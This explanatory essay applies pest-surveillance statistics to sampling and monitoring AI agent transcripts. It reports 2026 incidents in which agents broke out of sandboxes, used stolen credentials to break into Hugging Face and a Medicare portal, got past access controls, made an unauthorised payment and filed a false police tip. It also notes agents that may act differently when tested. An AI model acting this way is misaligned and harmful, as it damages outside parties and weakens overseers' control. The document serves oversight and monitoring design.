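# Designing runtime monitoring for rare dangerous AI behaviour using biosurveillance methods

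## Rare harmful actions by AI agents, and what pest surveillance is for

Runtime monitoring of AI agents means watching them as they work to catch the few actions that cause harm. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions with tools, such as running code or using websites. A session is one run of an agent on one task, and its transcript is the full record of the instructions, the text the model wrote, and every action and result. Companies hold enormous numbers of these transcripts. OpenAI's search of its own in the summer of 2026 covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). As far as anyone can tell, only a tiny share of sessions contains a harmful action.

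People who look for plant pests and invasive species have had a similar problem for much longer. They search forests, orchards and ports for organisms that are rare and easy to overlook. They cannot inspect every tree, and when they find nothing, they have to tell a government or trading partner what that means. Biosurveillance is the organised search for pests and diseases, together with the statistics for interpreting the results. Much of the statistics does not depend on what the searchers are looking for, which is why it is worth trying on AI agents.

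### Monitors, flags and reviewers

People can't read billions of transcripts, so a monitor, an automated system that is usually another AI model, reads them and flags the suspicious ones. A human reviewer then reads each flagged transcript and either confirms that the agent did something harmful or clears the transcript. The monitor can miss a harmful session, and the reviewer can mistakenly clear one that the monitor flagged.

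A monitor can check an action before or after it runs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's use of both approaches. During tests, a real-time classifier checks whether an agent is aggressively probing its testing environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly getting internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also ran monitors over transcripts of finished evaluations to look for cases where a model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated computer environment meant to contain it.

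Checking an action before it runs can prevent harm, unlike reviewing it afterward. But the check can use only the session so far, and each false alarm halts a task that was probably fine. Review can use the whole transcript, and a company can repeat it months later with a better monitor or a new question. Surveillance statistics fit review most naturally because their formulas require a defined population of units, the number searched, and the number of cases found.

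### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and onto the internet, where they used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). OpenAI then set up a public page of cases in which its agents had misbehaved, which listed 19 by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The earliest case dates from January and the latest from 6 October, but most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

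Two of the June cases show the range. In one, which OpenAI rated critical, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The site initially blocked the request, but the model got past the access controls. An automated grader, a second AI model that scored the work, marked some of the responses incorrect and others correct, so it did not catch the problem consistently. In the other case, on 26 June, a model completed a test task by making an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI found this in September, at least nine weeks later. Forlini adds that the company has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement-learning and evaluation traffic, which implies that some of it was previously unmonitored.

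The best-documented case is the breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into the Medicare statistics service and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. OpenAI discovered the breach only when the Hugging Face attack led it to review earlier training and evaluation activity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

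According to a timeline that Information Age assembled from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, OpenAI's security team had a written record of the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed the agency that runs Medicare 29 days later, on 10 September. The email sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours, and the agency's staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Better monitoring could have shortened the initial 54 days, but the rest of the delay was a matter of reporting. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its response as well as for the access itself.

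The law also deals mainly with reporting. The European Union's AI Act gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days for the most severe, as Fortune (2026) noted in its coverage of a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. But a company can report only the incidents it has found, and outsiders sometimes find them first, or could have. Fortune (2026) also described a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University where agents had left tens of thousands of requests for a single campus news address. The agents' own database queries and one user's access key were visible there.

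Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts the company's own cases into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

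Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filled in a police tip form with false information. The model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved homicide. It claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, buy things, give out personal details or send destructive input, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. The police marked the tip, dated 18 July, as spam. Anthropic found the case while investigating its own evaluations and internal use, and made it public 83 days after the date on the tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic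 has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these".

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the ones it reported in July and September, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

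Almost all of this happened in testing or training. Ordinary use has also produced cases, usually smaller ones. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) commented on an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The case became public through a news report.

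### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Three quantities describe a search of this kind. Prevalence is the share of sessions that contain a harmful action. Detection probability, which epidemiologists call sensitivity, is the chance that the monitor flags an examined harmful session and the reviewer confirms it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags. The table shows invented counts for a monitor run on a million sessions.

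| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags, reviewer confirms | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Monitor flags, reviewer clears | 5 | 9,999 | 10,004 |
| Monitor does not flag | 15 | 989,901 | 989,916 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. The monitor flags 85 of the 100 harmful sessions, but reviewers wrongly clear five of those, so the detection probability is 80%. The false-positive rate is 1% (9,999 of 999,900), which still leaves reviewers with 10,084 flagged transcripts, of which about one in 119 is harmful. The company sees only the top row. If it reports 80 harmful sessions per million, it understates the problem by a fifth. It can correct the figure (80 divided by 0.8 gives 100) only if it knows the detection probability.

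Published rates of harmful actions use different units. AAP reported that the UK's AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Prevalence by session counts the runs with at least one such action, so it is 10 in 122, or about 8%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates per completion (a single model output): under 0.01% for getting around restrictions and under 0.0002% for unauthorised data transfers. A session can contain many completions. With 100 in each session, two bad completions per million could amount to as many as 200 bad sessions per million.

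The choice of population matters even more. Anthropic's July review covered more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations, so a handful of incidents is a rate of a few per 100,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reported that the company later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and counted four incidents, or about one per 120 million. Both rates are valid, but they describe different populations, and the second is of very little use for judging how risky the cybersecurity tests were.

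### The three tasks of surveillance

The first purpose of pest surveillance is to find an outbreak before the pest is widespread, when treating a small area may still spare growers from destroying plants or spraying pesticide on a large scale. *Building integrated plant health surveillance* (Soubeyrand, Estoup and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda by 65 scientists, lists early detection and rapid response among the main conventional actions against emerging pests. Early detection could also help with AI agents. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases fall within two months. If one of them had come to light within days, the company might have cut its test models off from the live internet in May or June instead of later, and some of the other cases might never have happened.

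Once inspectors have found a pest, they carry out a delimiting survey to learn how far it has spread. They search outwards from the first find until they stop finding the pest, and they try to trace how it arrived. The retrospective reviews of summer 2026 served the same purpose. OpenAI started from the Hugging Face incident and found, among other things, the Medicare breach. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found a rough boundary, because the four incidents all occurred in evaluations built by a single outside partner.

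The third task is to support a claim of absence. A country that wants to export fruit may have to show that it is free of a certain fly, but inspectors can't check every piece of fruit. The statistical case is called proof of freedom, although it shows only, at some level of confidence, that the pest is absent or rarer than a threshold, the design prevalence, which the surveyors fix in advance. AI companies already make similar claims. For the evaluations it ran inside its own sandbox tooling, Anthropic reported no examples of a model breaking the sandbox boundary to reach external resources it was not supposed to access. The strength of such a claim depends on how many transcripts the monitors covered and on their detection probability.

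### How far the comparison with pests goes

The comparison is not new. In a September 2026 TIME article, *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, Perrigo (2026) took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that an AI escape could be on the horizon and offered invasive species as a way to understand the risks. Perrigo compared the dangers. Borrowing the design of pest surveys is a separate step, which could work even if agents behaved nothing like pests, because it requires only that the target is rare, the population is large and the inspection is imperfect.

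Some practical difficulties of pest surveillance also apply to monitoring AI agents. Soubeyrand and colleagues warn that surveillance built on lists of known pests covers only part of the problem, since many newly arriving species had caused no damage in their native range and had never lived outside it. Anthropic's list of forbidden actions had a similar gap, since it included logins and purchases but not forms. Soubeyrand and colleagues also note that inspectors have traditionally looked for visible symptoms, which some infestations hardly show.

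The comparison with pests is weakest on spread. A pest that inspectors miss will breed, becoming more harmful and easier to find the next year, whereas a harmful session usually just ends. Anthropic found that each of the cybersecurity incidents involved a single instance of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. There are signs that this may change. The Next Web reported that during the UK institute's tests, one agent left behind an access token and instructions, which later agents, including an OpenAI model, found and used. *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Barrett, 2026) describes research by the company suggesting that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across poorly secured gadgets. For now, though, a shared cause such as a misconfigured test environment seems a better explanation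 for clusters of incidents than anything resembling reproduction.

Cases are also harder to define for AI agents than for pests. Two entomologists will normally agree on whether an insect belongs to a given species, but whether an agent misbehaved can depend on what its instructions allowed. Some researchers object to the word "rogue". The computing professor Vishal Misra told Ortutay that "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," and blamed lax sandboxes. The people running a monitoring programme therefore have to write down their definition of harm before they count anything. Unlike an insect, an agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

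AI agents are easier to monitor than pests in one respect, because investigators can review transcripts of what the agents did earlier. OpenAI found the Medicare breach this way. An orchard inspector has no equivalent record, and can't go back in August to see the trees as they were in June.

Published work connecting the two fields includes Perrigo's article, which applies invasion biology to the risk of an AI escape, and a proposal by Soubeyrand and colleagues to use AI to help diagnose plant pests. Neither provides a sampling design for transcripts. The companies' disclosures contain some of the data needed for one, namely how many transcripts they searched and how many incidents they found. Converting those counts into a stated level of confidence also requires a detection probability and a design prevalence. The worked examples in later sections use published surveillance formulas with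 illustrative inputs, such as the 80% in the table above, which are not estimates of how any company's monitors perform.

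## The surveillance statisticians' case: a search that finds nothing can give a stated confidence

An inspector who examines a thousand trees and finds no beetles has not proved that the forest is free of them. Lázaro, Parnell and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Update of general guidelines for statistically sound and risk-based surveys of plant pests*, the European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA's) guide for national survey teams. To be certain of absence, surveyors would have to examine every host plant with a method that never misses the pest, and repeat the work often enough to catch new arrivals, which no plant-health service can do.

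Surveyors can calculate how likely their search was to find the pest if it had been there. Suppose that, in a forest where 1% of the trees had beetles, the search would have found at least one infested tree 95 times out of 100. Finding none is then good evidence that fewer than 1% of the trees have beetles. Even if the inspection method often misses infested trees, surveyors who know how often it does can compensate by examining more trees. A sceptical trading partner can also check the calculation instead of taking the inspectors' word for how hard they looked.

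### From livestock surveys to plant-health standards

Cannon and Roe set out the method for vets in *Livestock Disease Surveys* (1982), a field manual from the Australian Bureau of Animal Health. Martin, Meek and Willeberg (1987), in *Veterinary Epidemiology*, reprint the manual's formula and apply it to a herd of 1,000 pigs. If at least ten of the pigs have atrophic rhinitis, a disease of the snout, a vet who examines 258 pigs chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one case. To prove that a herd of 5,000 had no cases, the vet would have to examine virtually every pig. Martin and colleagues still thought sampling worthwhile, because a disease rarely affects only one animal in a herd. Infections spread, and even diseases that do not spread tend to cluster where local conditions cause them.

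Cannon and Roe's formula has no term for a test that misses cases. Cameron and Baldock (1998) objected in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* that most earlier surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both, and that these assumptions were "virtually always invalid". Their formula allows for missed cases, false alarms and small populations.

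International trade gave governments a reason to care about such calculations. The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) is a treaty under which governments agree on common plant-health standards. One of them, ISPM 4, covers pest free areas, from which a country can export plants on the basis that the pest is absent. IPPC's *Requirements for the establishment of pest free areas* (2024) replaced the original 1995 version. IPPC's *Draft revision of ISPM 4* (2023), the text that went forward for adoption, states that importing countries should not impose further measures against a pest once the exporter has properly established and maintained such an area. A good deal of trade can therefore depend on surveys that found nothing. Under the draft, detection surveys "should allow detection of the pest with an appropriate level of confidence".

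ISPM 6, the standard on surveillance, dates from 1997, and governments adopted a revised version in 2018. The draft they considered, IPPC's *Draft revision of ISPM 6* (2017), calls on plant-health services to record every observation, including those that did not find the pest. It also encourages them to state a survey's confidence level and its "minimum level of detection", which is another name for design prevalence. Neither draft sets a required value for either figure. But a company that reports only that it found no sandbox escapes in its transcripts does not meet even this mild standard.

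EFSA's *General guidelines for statistically sound and risk‐based surveys of plant pests* turned the general advice into a procedure. EFSA published them in 2020 at the European Commission's request, and Lázaro and colleagues updated them in November 2025. The guidelines give national survey teams a formula, free software to apply it, and a standard wording for the conclusion.

### Deriving the formula

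Let P be the design prevalence, S the detection probability, and n the number of sessions a company picks at random and examines. Suppose harmful sessions make up a fraction of exactly P in a very large population.

A randomly picked session is harmful with probability P. If it is harmful, the monitor and the reviewer together confirm it with probability S. One session therefore produces a confirmed case with probability P × S, and produces none with probability 1 − PS. The chance that n sessions all produce none is 1 − PS multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − PS)^n. Surveillance confidence, C, is the chance of the opposite outcome, at least one confirmed case:

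C = 1 − (1 − PS)^n

To find the sample size for a chosen confidence, rearrange this as (1 − PS)^n = 1 − C and take the logarithm of both sides, which brings n down from the exponent:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − PS)

Lázaro and colleagues give an example with perfect detection, where a clean survey of 59 plants is enough for 95% confidence at a design prevalence of 5%. The same survey gives only 45% confidence at a design prevalence of 1%, so a confidence level can't be interpreted without its design prevalence.

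With perfect detection (S = 1) and 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is ln 0.05, or about −3. When P is small, ln(1 − P) is about −P, so n ≈ 3/P, which statisticians call the rule of three. Conversely, if a perfect search of n units finds nothing, the prevalence is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Lázaro and colleagues ask how much a clean sample of 1,000 trees reveals about a population of a million, and how much more 10,000 would reveal. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3,000 trees are infested after the smaller sample, and fewer than about 300 after the larger one.

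When detection is imperfect, the shortcut becomes n ≈ 3/(PS). A search of this size would produce three confirmed cases on average, since that average is n × P × S. It would still find none by chance about one time in 20.

### The base example

A 2026 audit of benchmark transcripts used a calculation of this kind. As an example, suppose a company wants 95% confidence of detecting harmful sessions if they make up one in 100,000, and that its monitor and reviewers together confirm 70% of the harmful sessions they examine. PS is then 0.00001 × 0.7, or seven in a million, and

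n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.000007) ≈ 428,000 sessions

At the design prevalence, a sample of this size would on average contain about four harmful sessions, and the company would confirm three of them. If it confirms none, it can state with 95% confidence that harmful sessions are absent or rarer than one in 100,000. For 99% confidence, it would need about 658,000 sessions.

The same clean search is much weaker evidence against rarer problems. The confidence is 78% for a prevalence of one in 200,000 and only 26% for one in a million. Overestimating the detection probability also inflates the confidence. If the true probability were 35% instead of 70%, the company would report 95% confidence when the correct figure was 78%. If it were 10%, the correct figure would be 35%. The company would get no warning of the mistake, because a weaker monitor is more likely to find nothing.

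The formula also requires random selection. Martin and colleagues warn that without it nobody can quantify the confidence, however large the sample. They illustrate hidden bias with a survey that examines pigs' lungs at the slaughterhouse only on Wednesdays, when market customs may bring in a different sort of pig. A company could introduce a similar bias by sampling the transcripts that are easiest to retrieve, or by sampling only at an hour when its riskier test jobs do not run.

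A less obvious condition is that each harmful session gives the monitor an independent chance of detection. This fails if the 70% is an average over kinds of harm the monitor always catches and kinds it never catches. Suppose all the harmful sessions in a population are of one kind, and there is a 30% chance that the monitor never catches that kind. The company then could not raise its confidence above 70%, however many sessions it read.

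The company also has to decide which population its claim covers. If it spreads the 428,000 sessions evenly over ten test environments of equal size, it has 95% confidence about the ten taken together. For any one environment, it has examined only 42,800 sessions, which gives 26% confidence at the same design prevalence. To claim 95% confidence for each environment separately, it would need 428,000 sessions from each. Plant pest surveyors face the same choice, and Lázaro and colleagues ask them to divide an area into zones wherever conditions differ enough to change how the pest would behave.

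### Why reviewers must resolve every flag

With a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor will flag about 4,280 of the 428,000 sessions even if none is harmful. Reviewers have to resolve all of these flags before the formula applies, because C is the chance of at least one confirmed case, and an unreviewed flag might be a case. *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) lists "Specificity = 100%" as an assumption beside each version of the formula, which means that the whole process never mistakes a harmless unit for a case.

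Few tests meet that condition by themselves. The US agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) uses a version of the same formula, and its *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables* describes how investigators get close to the condition during outbreaks by repeating tests, sending positive samples to a second laboratory, or visiting the farm. APHIS notes that a stricter process also misses some true cases, so the detection probability has to describe the entire process. Lázaro and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the detection rates of inspection and laboratory testing. If inspectors pick up 70% of infested plants and the laboratory recognises 80% of those, the overall rate is 56%, and a survey of 100,000 plants with a 1% design prevalence must sample 533 plants for 95% confidence. Raising the two rates to 85% and 95% gives 81%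 overall and reduces the sample to 368. For AI agents, the monitor corresponds to the inspector and the human reviewer to the laboratory.

A company without enough reviewers to read every flag has to report a lower confidence. If reviewers read a random half of the 4,280 flags, the detection probability falls from 70% to 35%, and the confidence falls from 95% to 78%.

Cameron and Baldock's method allows for some false alarms. Ausvet's *FreeCalc*, an online calculator based on it, gives surveyors a sample size and a cut-point, which is the largest number of positive results they can accept and still claim freedom from disease. *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* (Green, 2024) provides a newer algorithm for the exact calculation. The method works when a herd disease would add noticeably to the false alarms, but it is impractical in the base example,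 where reading 4,280 transcripts is far easier. The number of false alarms would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 65, while the harmful sessions would add only about three flags. To distinguish those sessions' flags from chance variation, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, the company would need more than two billion sessions. It would also have to know its false-positive rate to within a few parts per million.

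If a reviewer confirms a case, the company can no longer claim absence. It might still show that harmful sessions are rarer than one in 100,000, but the one confirmed case raises the number of sessions needed from about 428,000 to about 678,000. In plant health, the more urgent response to a first find is a delimiting survey.

### When the population is small

The basic formula assumes an infinite population. In a finite one, each harmless session the company examines leaves fewer sessions that could be harmful, so it needs a smaller sample. Sergeant advises correcting for this when the sample exceeds about a tenth of the population, which in the base example means populations of fewer than about 4.3 million sessions.

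Let N be the number of sessions in the population, so that d = P × N of them are harmful at the design prevalence. Each harmful session has a chance n/N of being in the sample and a chance S of confirmation if it is. The company therefore misses it with probability 1 − Sn/N, and misses all d of them with probability of approximately (1 − Sn/N)^d. This gives

C = 1 − (1 − Sn/N)^d

n = (N/S) × [1 − (1 − C)^(1/d)]

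APHIS uses a slightly more exact version, which Cannon published in 2001. The two versions differ by at most two sessions for every sample size in the table, which uses the base example's values of P, S and C.

| Sessions in the population | Harmful sessions at one in 100,000 | Sessions to examine | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2 | 95% is out of reach | – |
| 300,000 | 3 | 271,000 | 90% |
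| 1,000,000 | 10 | 370,000 | 37% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 422,000 | 4.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 427,000 | 0.4% |

In the top row, the company falls short even if it examines every session. With two harmful sessions and a 30% chance of missing each, it misses both 9% of the time, so its confidence cannot exceed 91%.

Further down, the sample hardly grows while the population grows a hundredfold. Lázaro and colleagues report the same pattern for plants. With a 1% design prevalence and 80% detection, 15,000 plants require a sample of 370 and 60,000 require 373. This makes sampling attractive to a company with an enormous number of sessions, but only if it sets the threshold as a share of sessions. APHIS points out that detecting a fixed number of infected animals requires sampling a roughly constant proportion of the herd. A company that wants to detect ten harmful sessions, however many it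 runs, would have to examine 37% of its transcripts, which is 370,000 out of a million but 37 million out of 100 million.

### Who chooses the design prevalence

The formula does not determine what P should be. Lázaro and colleagues leave that decision to risk managers, the officials responsible for the consequences, who are asked to weigh the risk of missing the pest against the cost of a larger survey. Sometimes legislation fixes the value, as it does in the European Union for surveys that map outbreaks of *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that kills olive trees.

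The best reason to choose a particular design prevalence is that the pest can still be controlled below it. In an EFSA model of a million olive trees, authorities could still eradicate a *Xylella* outbreak that had reached 4,000 trees, even under the worst assumptions. A survey for that area should therefore use a design prevalence of 0.4% or less. A slow-spreading beetle may stay in a few small clusters for years, so it calls for a lower value than a fungus whose spores quickly reach every field. Officials also use lower values once they have found the pest. For a fungal disease of citrus trees, EFSA's examples use 1% for routine surveys in farming areas, 0.5% in farming areas next to an outbreak, and 0.1% to map the outbreak itself.

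Other choices of design prevalence are less well justified. Many surveys use 1%, and Lázaro and colleagues say the motive for this is "not entirely clear". They advise officials to convert the percentage into a count, since 1% of a million plants is 10,000 infested plants. Officials with a fixed budget can also work backwards from the sample they can afford. With 100 inspections, 80% detection and 95% confidence, the design prevalence is 3.7%. That may be too high to be reassuring, but the officials at least know what prevalence their budget lets them detect.

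A default design prevalence of 1% would be far too high for agents, because it would allow 10,000 harmful sessions in every million. A company could instead start from the number of harmful sessions it considers unacceptable. If it runs ten million sessions a month and sets the limit at 100 minor violations, the design prevalence is one in 100,000, as in the base example. If a single break-in to an outside server would be unacceptable, the design prevalence is one in ten million. Then d = 1 in the finite-population formula, and even searching every session gives only 70% confidence, the same as the detection probability.

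Plant surveyors also have a justification for their thresholds that agent monitoring mostly lacks. A breeding pest soon spreads beyond one tree in a million, so showing that it infests fewer than 1% of trees can be nearly as good as showing that it is absent. The closest parallel for agents comes from Martin and colleagues, who note that some diseases cluster because of local conditions. Similarly, a badly configured test environment might cause harm in a substantial share of its sessions, so a search of that environment could use a fairly high design prevalence. Isolated mistakes in ordinary use have no such minimum rate, so a company can claim only that they are rarer than the threshold.

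The company that runs the agents would probably choose the threshold itself, unless a regulator or customer insisted on a particular one. Plant health has a similar conflict of interest. According to Australia's *National Policy on Pest Freedom Programs and Pest Absence*, the exporting country's own plant-protection organisation determines whether a pest is present. The importing country has some protection, because under the draft of ISPM 6 these organisations should disclose their survey methods on request. It can also refuse the imports, which puts it in a stronger position than people whose websites an agent might damage.

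Surveyors also choose the confidence level, commonly 95%, but APHIS suggests a higher value for searches that people repeat often. An inspector who checks 100 shipments a month at 95% confidence could miss up to five infected ones every month, or up to one at 99%. A company that separately checks 100 test environments each month has the same reason to prefer 99%.

### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability of absence

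Lázaro and colleagues explain the usual 95% confidence level by imagining the same survey carried out 20 times while the pest is present at the design prevalence. Surveyors should expect to miss the pest in one of the 20. The 95% is therefore the chance that a survey finds the pest when it is present at that prevalence, but someone reading a clean report wants to know how likely it is that the pest is absent.

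Suppose a company has 1,000 test environments. Harmful sessions occur at exactly the design prevalence in 900 of them and never occur in the other 100. The company searches each environment with 95% confidence. It finds the problem in 855 of the 900 and misses it in 45, and it finds nothing in the other 100. That makes 145 clean reports, of which 100 are correct, so the probability that the problem is absent after a clean report is 69%. If only 100 of the 1,000 environments had the problem, the same search would produce 905 clean reports, of which 900, or more than 99%, would be correct. When half the environments have the problem, the probability of absence is about 95%, which may partly explain why people confuse it with the confidence of the search.

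The probability of freedom thus depends on how common the problem was to begin with, so statisticians need a prior to calculate it. *Spatially-explicit wildlife surveillance to prove freedom from diseases or pests* supplies one for bovine tuberculosis in New Zealand's wildlife. Surveillance confidence needs no prior, so two parties who disagree about how likely the problem was can still agree on how good the search was.

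EFSA's standard wording for a clean survey makes the mistake easy, because the area is declared free from the pest "based on a survey with a confidence level of" some percentage and a stated design prevalence. A company could avoid the ambiguity with a longer statement: "We examined 428,000 randomly selected sessions, resolved every flag and confirmed no harmful action. If one session in 100,000 had been harmful, and we had a 70% chance of detecting each harmful session, a search like this would have found at least one 95% of the time."

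## Risk-based sampling: searching where harm is most likely

An inspector looking for a wood-boring beetle usually starts with the trees around a port that unloads timber, because such beetles often travel in wood. Risk-based sampling means examining more of the units where the problem is more likely and correcting the calculation for that choice. With one plausible-looking assumption about AI agents, it cuts the sample in the base example from about 428,000 sessions to about 41,700, but the confidence then depends on that assumption as well as on the detection probability.

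Surveyors express the assumption as a relative risk, the probability of infestation in one group divided by the probability in a baseline group, which has a relative risk of 1. Lázaro and colleagues reproduce EFSA's relative risks for citrus black spot, a fungal disease: 1.5 for lemon trees, 1.4 for late-maturing sweet oranges, and 1 for other citrus. EFSA based them on published research, field observations and expert opinion. Lemon trees flower several times a year, so the fungus has more chances to infect young fruit in suitable weather.

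### Correcting for unequal sampling

Suppose the agent has wide permissions in 5% of a company's sessions, meaning that it can change systems well beyond its task, and that these sessions are 20 times as likely to be harmful as the rest. Both figures are invented. The design prevalence (one in 100,000), detection probability (70%) and target confidence (95%) are the same as in the base example.

It would be a mistake simply to multiply the design prevalence by 20 for the wide-permission sessions. The average over all sessions would then be almost two in 100,000, so the company would be testing for a commoner problem than the one in its claim. The relative risks have to be rescaled so that the average stays at the design prevalence. If group i makes up a share w_i of all sessions and has relative risk R_i, its prevalence is

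P_i = P × R_i / (w_1R_1 + w_2R_2 + …)

The denominator is the average relative risk, here 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95. This gives

P_wide = 0.00001 × 20 / 1.95 ≈ 0.0001026, or one in 9,750

P_other = 0.00001 × 1 / 1.95 ≈ 0.0000051, or one in 195,000

Let S_i be the detection probability in group i, and n_i the number of sessions the company examines there. The basic formula applies within each group, and the groups' chances of producing no confirmed case multiply, so

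C = 1 − the product over all groups of (1 − P_iS_i)^n_i

If the company examines only wide-permission sessions, the product has one term, and

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001026 × 0.7) ≈ 41,700 sessions

A company that skipped the rescaling would have stopped at about 21,400 sessions, which gives 78% confidence.

The next table shows what happens to the 41,700-session search if the true relative risk is not 20.

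| True relative risk of wide permissions | Confidence from 41,700 wide-permission sessions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 95% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 1 | 25% |

In the last row, wide permissions make no difference to risk, so the 41,700 sessions give the same chance of detection as a random sample of that size, 1 − (1 − 0.000007)^41,700 ≈ 25%. A clean result would not reveal that the assumed difference in risk was wrong, just as it would not reveal an overestimated detection probability.

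Even if the relative risk really is 20, about 49% of harmful sessions are among the 95% of sessions that the company never examined. The company has direct evidence only that harmful sessions are rarer than one in 9,750 where permissions are wide, and it infers the rate elsewhere from the assumed ratio.

The reduction in sample size depends on the risky group's size as well as its relative risk. Wide-permission sessions make up 5% of sessions but contain 51% of the harm, so sampling only these sessions shrinks the sample by a factor of about 10 (51/5). This factor can never exceed the relative risk, so a survey that examined only lemon trees would reduce the work by at most a third.

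### Scenario trees

In practice, surveillance usually involves several risk factors and more than one way of finding a case. Before 2007, a government could calculate its confidence that a disease was absent from a structured survey, but had to judge more complex evidence qualitatively. Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007), in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, proposed a way to quantify that evidence too. For each part of the surveillance system, they drew a scenario tree that traces every way a unit could be infected and then found or missed. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (2024) calls this the current reference method for complex systems. Hammond, Martin and colleagues (2008) applied it to plant pests, where targeted surveillance does not qualify as a representative survey.

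A tree has three kinds of node. Category nodes split the population into groups with different risks, an infection node splits each group into infected and uninfected units, and detection nodes show whether surveillance finds the infected ones. *Relative Contribution of Each Component of the French Ante-Mortem Surveillance System*, which applies the method to tuberculosis in cattle, describes how to multiply the probabilities along each path and then add the products for the paths that end in detection.

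A tree for agents could branch first on permissions, then on the type of task, then on the type of monitor. Suppose that 10% of sessions at each permission level are security tests, which carry four times the risk of other tasks. Suppose also that one monitor reads the full transcripts of wide-permission sessions, while a cheaper one reads only the agent's actions in the other sessions. The detection probability after review is 70% for the first monitor and 40% for the second. Each row of the table is one path through the tree, with prevalences rescaled to average one in 100,000.

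| Permissions | Task | Monitor | Share of sessions | Prevalence | Detection probability | Confirmed cases expected in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Security test | Full transcript | 0.5% | 1 in 3,170 | 70% | 2.21 |
| Wide | Other | Full transcript | 4.5% | 1 in 12,700 | 70% | 0.55 |
| Narrow | Security test | Actions only | 9.5% | 1 in 63,400 | 40% | 0.06 |
| Narrow | Other | Actions only | 85.5% | 1 in 253,500 | 40% | 0.02 |

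For a session picked at random, the first path has a probability of 0.05 × 0.10 × (1/3,170) × 0.70, or about 1.1 in a million. The four paths together come to about 5.5 in a million, so a random sample would need about 541,000 sessions for 95% confidence. If the company instead examines 10,000 sessions from each row, or 40,000 in total, it can expect 2.84 confirmed cases at the design prevalence, which gives 94% confidence. More than three-quarters of the expected cases come from the first row.

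The tree makes its assumptions visible, but they may still be wrong. It multiplies relative risks of 20 and 4 to give security tests with wide permissions a relative risk of 80. If wide permissions are risky mainly because security tests tend to have them, this counts the same risk twice.

Martin, Cameron and Greiner's trees are stochastic, so an uncertain input can be a range of values instead of a single best guess. This can change the result substantially. If the relative risk in the earlier search of 41,700 wide-permission sessions is equally likely to be 20, 5 or 1, using the average, 8.7, gives 84% confidence. Averaging the confidence over the three cases gives only 64%, because a high relative risk adds little to confidence that is already high, while a low one reduces it sharply.

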